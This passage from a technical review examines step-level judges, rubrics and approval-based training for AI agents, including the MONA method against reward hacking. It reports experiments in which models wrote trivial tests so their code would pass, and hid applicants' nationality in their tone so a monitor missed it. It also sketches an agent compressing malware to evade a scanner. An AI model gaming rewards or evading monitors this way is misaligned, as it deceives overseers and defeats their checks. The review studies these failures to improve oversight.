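The agent had already learned from 20,000 recorded trajectories before SPORT began, but those trajectories weren't essential. SPORT raised the original Qwen2-VL-7B model's GTA score from 42.31% to 55.13% without them, slightly more than fine-tuning on the trajectories did. Pairs that used the recorded trajectories as the preferred examples and the agent's own attempts as the dispreferred ones were less effective than SPORT's pairs, raising the fine-tuned agent's score only to 55.13% with the same amount of preference data. This agrees with the finding by Lai and colleagues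 that a model learns more from correct steps it has sampled itself.

To test the verifier, Li and colleagues asked 20 researchers to make the same kind of choice at 50 steps each, and the researchers agreed with the verifier on 82% of the choices. The researchers judged steps by the accuracy of the code, the choice of tool and the inputs to the tool. The agreement therefore shows that the verifier applied these criteria much as people do, but not how often the chosen step was more likely to lead to a correct answer.

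The verifier also had access to something close to ground truth. Code errors occurred in 81.94% of the rejected actions and 18.35% of the chosen ones. If both percentages cover the same pairs, then in at least 63% of pairs only the rejected action produced an error. A program could have labelled those pairs by checking for an error message.

A program that picked any action that ran without error might have done about as well as the verifier on this measure. With four rejected actions for every chosen one, about 69% of all sampled actions failed. If failures were independent, all five candidates would fail about 16% of the time, so the program would choose a failing action about 16% of the time, close to the verifier's 18.35%.

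Code can run without errors and still call the wrong tool. In one example, two searches both ran, and the verifier chose the one comparing a smartphone with its mid-range competitors over the one comparing it with a single rival. But the experiments don't include a version trained only on error messages, so it is unclear how much the verifier's choices added. For the market report, the signal from error messages would mostly be missing, because a search for the wrong sales figures can run without errors just as a search for the right ones can.

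Judging took only 3.4 of the procedure's 82 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues are more concerned about how broadly the verifier applies. They acknowledge that it relies heavily on handwritten rules and prompts and handles unusual cases less well.

### Conversations

Negotiations and arguments between friends also have no stored answer to check the outcome against. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations in which each speaker has private goals. The paper calls errors in social dialogue "a relatively ambiguous concept", in contrast to mathematics, and so defines them more loosely. A turn counts as an error if it was critical to the speaker's goal and a different reply could have done more for that goal or for the relationship between the speakers.

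Their agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B, was first trained on conversations generated by GPT-4-turbo. It then held its own conversations, and when one scored below 7 out of 10 for achieving its goal, GPT-4o picked out the erroneous turn. The agent replayed the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the researchers kept the best new version if it scored higher than the original. GPT-4o then selected the stretch of the new conversation responsible for the higher score, and the researchers paired it with a stretch of the same length from the original.

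SDPO thus compares segments, about 90% of them three turns long, rather than single steps. Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason for matching the lengths. In their derivation, the reward for every turn contains the same unknown constant, $\beta \log Z$. Comparing $T_w$ turns with $T_l$ turns leaves the term

$$(T_w - T_l)\,\beta \log Z,$$

which vanishes only if the lengths are equal. The original derivation of DPO has one such constant per prompt, which cancels for any lengths, so the argument depends on treating each turn separately. But the experiments do favour equal lengths. When the agent talked to a copy of itself, segments of three turns on both sides gave a goal score of 8.40. With three dispreferred turns against five preferred ones, the score was 8.07. When the dispreferred segment was the longer one, training collapsed and the agent could no longer hold a conversation.

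With 1,019 pairs, SDPO produced the best scores among the training methods. The goal score runs from 0 to 10 and the relationship score from −5 to 5:

| Training | Goal, talking to itself | Goal, talking to GPT-4o | Relationship, talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 2.78 |
| DPO on single turns | 7.95 | 7.80 | 2.97 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 3.03 |
| DMPO, a variant of ETO with a different loss | 8.28 | 8.00 | 2.98 |
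| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 3.16 |

Strict step-level pairs (second row) helped least. A single reply rarely decides the outcome of a negotiation, and Ma and colleagues found that training on the first turn of a segment hardly changed the probabilities of the turns after it.

GPT-4o assigned all these scores. It had also located the errors, chosen the segments and taken part in some of the training conversations, so the final score was not independent of the training signal. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-4o, which got 7.90 when talking to a copy of itself. This could mean that the smaller model had become the better negotiator, or that it had learned to produce responses that GPT-4o rates highly.

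Ma and colleagues chose the goal and relationship scores because GPT-4o's ratings on them agree closely with people's. But a judge that agrees with people about ordinary conversations can still overrate an agent trained on its preferences. One possible sign of this is that all the preference methods made the agent talk more. Ma and colleagues argue that good social strategies take more words, and SDPO still did better than the other multi-turn methods when they cut its conversations off after ten turns. They didn't have people grade the trained agents' conversations.

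Three of the authors checked 40 of the pairs. On average, they judged GPT-4o's choice of the erroneous turn correct in 27.3 cases, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2.0. In most of the ambiguous cases, the choice seemed reasonable but nobody could say whether it was the best. Only 5% of the choices were clearly wrong, but another 27% were ambiguous in a way that has no obvious counterpart in arithmetic.

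### Rollouts with a judge at the end

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2026), Shen, Xia and colleagues adapt the Monte Carlo estimate to qualities that no program can check. They run $M$ rollouts from a step, as one would in mathematics, and have a judge assess each finished attempt in place of the answer check. The label for step $t$ is

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[J(y_{1:t},\, y^{(m)}_{t+1:n}) = \text{positive}\big] > \frac{1}{2}\right],$$

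where $y_{1:t}$ is the attempt up to and including the step, $y^{(m)}_{t+1:n}$ is the $m$-th continuation, and $J$ is the judge's verdict. A step gets a positive label if the judge likes more than half of the attempts that follow from it.

To calibrate the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, the researchers had people label 200 solutions to mathematics problems for how engaging the explanations were, then adjusted the model's prompt until its verdicts matched 75.8% of the labels. They then ran eight rollouts per step and required at least five positive verdicts for a positive label.

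The judge's mistakes weaken this signal considerably. Suppose 70% of the continuations from a step are engaging. The step would get a positive label 81% of the time with a perfect judge, but only 60% of the time with a judge that is wrong about a random 24.2% of solutions. The difference between two steps' apparent success rates also shrinks to about half its true size, so detecting it as reliably takes nearly four times as many rollouts. If the judge's mistakes are systematic, more rollouts won't correct them.

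Rollouts are even harder in tutoring, because each continuation needs a student. For these conversations, Shen and colleagues skip rollouts and have GPT-4o judge the dialogue so far. On 80 held-out conversations with Socratic Mind, a Python programming tutor, GPT-4o predicted with 66% accuracy whether the student had rated the session highly. The researchers trained a process reward model on GPT-4o's labels, used it to score five possible replies at a given point in a conversation, and made a step-level pair from the best and worst. In mathematics, the pairs compared whole solutions.

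The model learned from pairs for accuracy and pairs for engagement at the same time. Ordinary DPO puts both through a single output layer, while the new method gives each objective its own layer and averages the two when the model is in use. The scores are percentages:

| Training | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, engagement | Tutoring, accuracy | Tutoring, engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
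| None | 71.1 | 50.1 | 65.6 | 32.2 |
| DPO, one output layer | 72.5 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 44.6 |
| DPO, separate output layers | 72.5 | 87.3 | 68.9 | 45.1 |

Only the accuracy scores for mathematics are based on stored answers, and they barely changed. A calibrated judge scored engagement in mathematics. For tutoring, a model simulated the student's next message and a trained process reward model scored the result. The same kinds of scorer that chose the training pairs therefore also measured the large gains. This makes Shen and colleagues' additional checks, by other models and by people, more important than usual.

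Shen and colleagues raised the untrained model's engagement score from 51% to 72% by using the engagement reward model to pick each step while the untrained model was writing. Simply asking the untrained model for an engaging solution raised the score almost as much, to 70%.

### Rubrics for each step

A judge's overall verdict doesn't explain the score, and a rubric is one way to make the reasons explicit. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing rubric methods score whole attempts and use a judge that stays the same throughout training. An agent that at first answers without searching soon learns to search and starts making other mistakes, such as looking up the wrong person, so a criterion like "did the agent search?" is no longer useful.

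ARCO therefore trains a second model alongside the agent. For each action, this model writes three criteria suited to the situation, such as whether an early search targets the right entity or whether a final answer is supported by what the agent has read. It scores the action on each criterion from −1 to 1 and averages the scores to get the step's reward $s_t$. The agent learns from these rewards through reinforcement learning, without preference pairs.

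The scoring model still needs ground truth. Its training minimises

$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R(\tau)\Big)^2,$$

where $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the agent's answer exactly matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. The step scores have to add up to the outcome, much as in the regression that Jia and colleagues analyse. A second term keeps the wording of the rubrics close to examples written by GPT-5.4, because otherwise the model could fit the outcomes with meaningless text. This also limits how far the criteria can change as the agent improves.

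Tian, Zhang and colleagues tested ARCO on three sets of multi-step questions, using 500 questions from each. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for agents based on Qwen3-4B:

| Source of the reward | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 35.4 | 60.8 | 23.2 |
| Stored answers (Search-R1) | 39.4 | 63.4 | 24.8 |
| Stored answers (R1-Searcher) | 41.0 | 62.0 | 26.0 |
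| Unchanging judge, one fixed rubric per question (RaR) | 38.0 | 61.4 | 26.6 |
| Unchanging judge, new rubric for each attempt (CARMO) | 34.8 | 59.4 | 22.2 |
| Unchanging judge, rubrics updated during training (RLER) | 32.2 | 61.0 | 24.4 |
| ARCO | 42.8 | 65.2 | 27.4 |

ARCO came first on all three sets, and again with a Llama model, but its leads over the next best method were only 0.8 to 2.8 points, and with 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points. Writing the rubric seems to help. The HotPotQA score fell from 42.8% to 39.8% when the second model predicted step scores without writing criteria first, and to 38.0% when it used the same three criteria for every step.

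The results for the unchanging judges are more relevant to tasks without checkable answers. In 17 of 18 comparisons across both models and all three test sets, these methods scored below both methods that rewarded correct answers. With CARMO, the Qwen agent scored slightly lower on every test set than it did with imitation alone. Tian and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, and may not have tuned them as carefully. The questions also have short factual answers, so exact matching is close to ideal and a judge can add little.

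ARCO corrects its scores against the stored answers after every batch of attempts, which avoids the weakness of the unchanging judges. A trainer would first need a replacement for $R(\tau)$ to use it for the cargo-bike report.

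## Can step-by-step judgement oversee work whose result nobody can check?

The cargo-bike company would learn something about how good its market report was by trying to sell bikes in Poland. But that would take years, and sales would also depend on prices, competitors and luck. In other cases, an agent could produce results that no expert understands well enough to check.

One proposal for overseeing work whose result nobody can check is to approve the steps instead. If a person or a trusted model can tell whether each step is sensible, an agent can learn from these approvals without anyone scoring the final result.

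### The argument for approving steps

Lightman and colleagues gave safety, as well as accuracy, as a reason to label steps. Step labels reward reasoning that people have endorsed, whereas an outcome reward goes to any method that gets the right result, including one people would reject if they saw it.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops the argument for agents. It addresses *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Some hacks take a single action, such as telling users what they want to hear. Others need several actions that achieve nothing separately, such as covering a camera and later doing something the camera would have recorded. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because the early actions can look harmless and also weaken the checks on later ones.

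Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it chooses each action for its immediate reward plus everything that follows:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big[\, r(h_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\,V(h_{t+1}) \,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step and $V$ is the expected future reward. If covering the camera leads to high rewards later, $V$ passes some of the credit back to that action. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes $V$ and puts an overseer's opinion in its place:

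$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(h_t,a) + r^A(h_t,a) \,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training teaches it only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer. Because the approvals happen during training, the overseer can spend far longer on a step than the agent did. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a single approval could draw on a prediction market or a research project.

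The MONA paper proves that its method removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for example by making a bad action look good.

Step-level preference pairs fit this scheme well. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ changes only the probability of the next action. A judge can choose the preferred action by thinking ahead, but must not base the choice on what actually happened afterwards.

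### MONA's experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks with a deliberate flaw in the reward. Both methods received the same rewards.

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, but not on how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the program is the share of those tests it passes. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a higher reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. MONA gave the test-writing step no credit for the program's later score, so writing easy tests brought no advantage.

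The second task is to approve or reject loan applications without considering nationality. The model rewrites the application without the nationality, then decides from that version alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of 61,468 dollars and expenses of 61,113 dollars had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but warned that an English teacher with the same finances had very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as it could without using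 nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference.

The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. More generally, penalising what a model writes in its visible reasoning can teach it to leave out a consideration while still acting on it.

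In the third task, an agent in a small grid world should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box falling in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and collect a reward of 1 for each. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the total reward, so blocking the camera increases the total if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

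MONA's approvals in the grid world came from a policy that already did the task properly. When the researchers added random errors to these approvals, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task. Even with large errors, some planning horizon was long enough for the agent to do well but too short for it to learn the trick.

These results support the claim about incentives. They are much weaker evidence that approvals could train an agent to do forty steps of open-ended research, because the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. The researchers also had good tests and correct loan decisions for detecting the hacks.

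#### When approval depends on outcomes

Another version of the loan experiment is directly relevant to step-level pairs. The researchers gave the rewritten application to a frozen model and used its loan decision as the approval, in place of a judge's. The hack returned, as the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality.

IPR scores actions in a similar way, by averaging the results of rollouts from a frozen copy of the agent. Such Monte Carlo estimates therefore can't provide MONA's protection, and neither can the outcome check in Critical Step Optimization (CSO). A trainer who wants that protection has to give up the evidence from outcomes that made many step labels more accurate and improved CSO's results.

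This drawback may be acceptable when the outcome measure is badly flawed. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because today's agents can do only limited harm and the method may prevent them from learning unfamiliar strategies that work well.

### Is a step easier to judge than a whole attempt?

In SPORT, Li, Gao and colleagues' method for training multimodal agents, a judge picks the best of five actions without seeing a finished answer. This is reasonable when an action fails visibly. A tool call that returns an error has failed whatever the agent does next, so a judge can recognise the failure without reading the other steps.

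Whole reports are harder to compare because they differ in many ways at once. *QUEST* tried DPO on pairs of research reports ranked by rubric scores, but the reports didn't improve, and training was unstable and prone to overfitting. The researchers suspect that small differences in score often didn't reflect real differences in quality. Two possible searches differ in fewer ways, so they may be easier to rank, but *QUEST* didn't try step-level pairs.

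But the value of many steps depends on what comes later. Suppose the market-report agent opens a long document on parking rules in Warsaw. The document could change the whole sales forecast if it shows that delivery firms can stop cargo bikes where vans are banned, but a judge approving the step in advance would have to guess whether it does, and could mistake the step for a detour. Even experts can misjudge such steps. Top Go players thought the program AlphaGo had blundered with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and only later saw that the move was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it.

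Sensible steps can also add up to a bad plan. The agent might read ten relevant articles from respectable publications, all based on the same press release. Reading each one is reasonable, but the report ends up with one source instead of ten. A judge could notice this by comparing each article with the earlier ones, but it would then be assessing the whole attempt so far. MONA doesn't solve this problem, because it removes the incentive to work towards a hidden reward, and an agent can make ten reasonable choices and write a poor report even without that incentive.

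Small risks accumulate too. If each of 40 steps has a 2% chance of seriously damaging the result, a judge could reasonably approve each one, but the chance that none of them does so is only 45%.

Errors can also lead to further errors. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate software through the screen, describes this for agents trained to imitate demonstrations. If an agent errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of its steps, the expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows in proportion to $H\varepsilon$, but the worst-case loss in performance can grow in proportion to $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can take the agent into situations its training didn't cover. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, one early mistake could spoil most of the attempt. An agent that has learned to copy approved steps could have the same problem.

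#### Judging unfinished answers

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* provides some direct evidence by using language models to judge complete and unfinished answers to medical and scientific questions. When a judge chose among 4 to 40 complete answers, its choice scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings tested. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40.

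For unfinished answers, the policy wrote several possible continuations at each stage. The judge scored each partial answer by its potential to become a good complete one, and the policy continued from the best. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, were:

| Method | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no judge | 55.1 | 52.2 |
| 4 continuations per stage, judge keeps 1 | 45.7 | 53.0 |
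| 8 continuations per stage, judge keeps 2 | 49.1 | 61.9 |
| 20 continuations per stage, judge keeps 5 | 54.8 | 66.0 |

The judge helped with medicine but not with science, although it had the scoring rubric in both cases. Across both policies and both judges, this search did worse than a single answer in 7 of 24 settings. The comparison with complete answers isn't exact, because writing in stages may itself have affected the answers. Still, it doesn't support the idea that judging a part is generally easier than judging the whole.

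Trainers can choose larger steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For the market report, one step might be an estimate of annual sales together with all the searches behind it. The judge could then see that ten articles shared a source. But a longer step leaves more room for a hack within it, and MONA does not protect against single-step hacks. In the coding task, for example, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output.

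### What an agent learns from a judge

A judge that assesses steps well at first can become less reliable during training. Suppose its score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers then raises quality, on average, by only half as much as it raises the score. Training can make this worse, because the policy can learn to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

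#### Judges that prefer machine writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta and several universities found that language models usually preferred machine-written sections of academic papers to the originals, a bias that training could easily amplify. The researchers removed a section from high-quality papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the originals, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second text. They chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, the replacement scored higher every time.

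Li, Jin and colleagues assume that the expert's section is better, which won't always be true. But they identify a fault in the rubrics, which were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A section could score well by repeating material from the whole paper, while the expert's section lost points for details the expert had deliberately left out.

This experiment compared whole sections, and the researchers didn't train a model on the verdicts that favoured machine writing. But a step-level judge could easily have the same bias, because each additional fact can look like an improvement on its own, even if the finished report is too long and unfocused.

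#### Accurate judges and useful judges

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested whether accurate judgments produce better models. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small policies to answer medical and scientific questions, with rewards from one of two judges. The judges assessed whole answers against a list of criteria, and the researchers varied how the judges reported their verdicts.

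In one experiment, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or scored it from 0 to 10. The numeric scores led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. But that judge's verdicts were less accurate in all four settings where the researchers measured them.

The likely reason is that finer scores produce fewer ties. The researchers used GRPO, which needs differences between rewards. If six of a policy's eight answers to a question receive the same score, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. A less accurate judge that separates the answers can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that gives them all the same score.

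In other comparisons, the more accurate judge was also more useful. When the judge assessed all the criteria in one call instead of separately, its accuracy fell in 7 of 8 settings, and the resulting policy was better in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

Many of the differences between policies were small compared with the variation between runs. The study also counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the majority of three stronger models, one of which graded the final policies. It therefore shows that agreement with stronger models does not reliably predict how useful a judge will be in training, but not how often either judge was right by human standards.

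#### Do different judges agree?

In *QUEST*, two judges ranked most pairs of research reports the same way. This is somewhat reassuring, because an agent trained on one judge's scores would probably also score well with the other.

However, this test also compared whole reports, and judges can share a bias. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, which come from different companies, both favoured machine-written sections over expert-written ones.

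### Correcting the judge

#### Retraining it

Li, Jin and colleagues try to remove the bias by changing the rubrics. A language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions for producing the rubrics, which are meant to score expert writing above the policy's. The policy then trains on the new rubrics. It may learn to satisfy them without matching the experts in other ways, so the researchers look for its remaining faults and write new rubrics in the next round.

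They trained Qwen3.5-27B on two rounds of rubrics and kept a third for testing. The scores below are on a scale where the human originals get 10, with GPT-5.6 as the judge:

| Model | First rubrics, used in training | Second rubrics, used in training | Third rubrics, not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The model gained 3.2 points on the first rubrics but only 1.2 on the third. Judged on the first rubrics alone, it would seem to write better than the experts. New rubrics can therefore show that progress is partly specific to the old ones. Some of the improvement seems real, because the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2 in a blind comparison based on their own papers.

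The judge still has to be good enough to apply the rubrics. For Wikipedia articles, the same method raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, and the researchers suspect the training judge was too weak. When Qwen3.5-27B applied the improved rubrics, it rated stories and Wikipedia sections written by another model above the human originals.

This remedy also needs examples of expert work, which would be hard to find for individual steps. A company's archive may contain good market reports, but it is unlikely to record every search the analysts made and every idea they abandoned. For work beyond human ability, there are no expert examples.

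#### Checking against the environment

Trainers can also use evidence that the judge didn't produce, such as the database records that ThinkingBox checks. Hu and colleagues consider such evidence easier to audit than preference labels, but still incomplete and possible to exploit.

Even a judge that knows the right answer can be a poor replacement for running a program. Li, Jin and colleagues generated conversations about coding tasks and ran the code to select the conversations useful for training. This raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 21.0 to 34.0. When a language model instead compared the solutions with the correct answer, the average rose only to 25.0, and the score on one set of competition problems fell from 36.8 to 28.0.

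Research reports can't be run, but some of their claims can be checked. In *QUEST*, a language model opens the web pages that a report cites and decides whether they support its claims. The agent's reward is

$$R = 0.75\,s_{\text{rubric}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{fact}}\,s_{\text{rubric}},$$

where $s_{\text{rubric}}$ is the rubric score and $s_{\text{fact}}$ is the share of citations that the pages support, leaving out unclear cases. Multiplying the two scores means that good citations can't rescue a bad report. But a report with one well-supported citation gets the same $s_{\text{fact}}$ as a report with fifty, so an agent could raise this score by citing only its safest claims.

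For the cargo-bike report, this check could confirm that a trade association gave a figure of 9,000 sales, but not whether that was the right figure to use or whether the company should enter the market.

Another limit, suggested by MONA's results, is that training an agent on a check gives it a reason to influence what the check finds, if it can. A page that somebody else published is therefore safer evidence than a test the agent wrote.

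#### Human spot checks

People can read a sample of the work and of the judge's decisions. *QUEST* compared 110 decisions by its automatic evaluators with human assessments, and 108 agreed. In the other two, the evaluator had accepted a wrong answer, the kind of error an agent in training could exploit. These evaluators were for tasks with verifiable requirements, not open-ended reports.

Such checks are slow. Ten people inspected 100 of the verifiable tasks, with their scoring rules and sample answers, and a single task could take more than an hour. A sample of this size finds common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If an agent exploits the judge in 1% of its attempts, a random sample of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of including at least one case. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%.

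Farquhar and colleagues recommend more monitoring for current systems, but warn against using a monitor's alerts as a training signal in ordinary reinforcement learning. They imagine an agent that discovers it can make money by sending malicious software. If training penalises the agent whenever a scanner detects the code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An agent could also learn to hide bad steps from human reviewers if their verdicts fed into the reward. Keeping some of the reviewers' checks out of training preserves an independent test, but the reviewers still have to be able to recognise a bad step.
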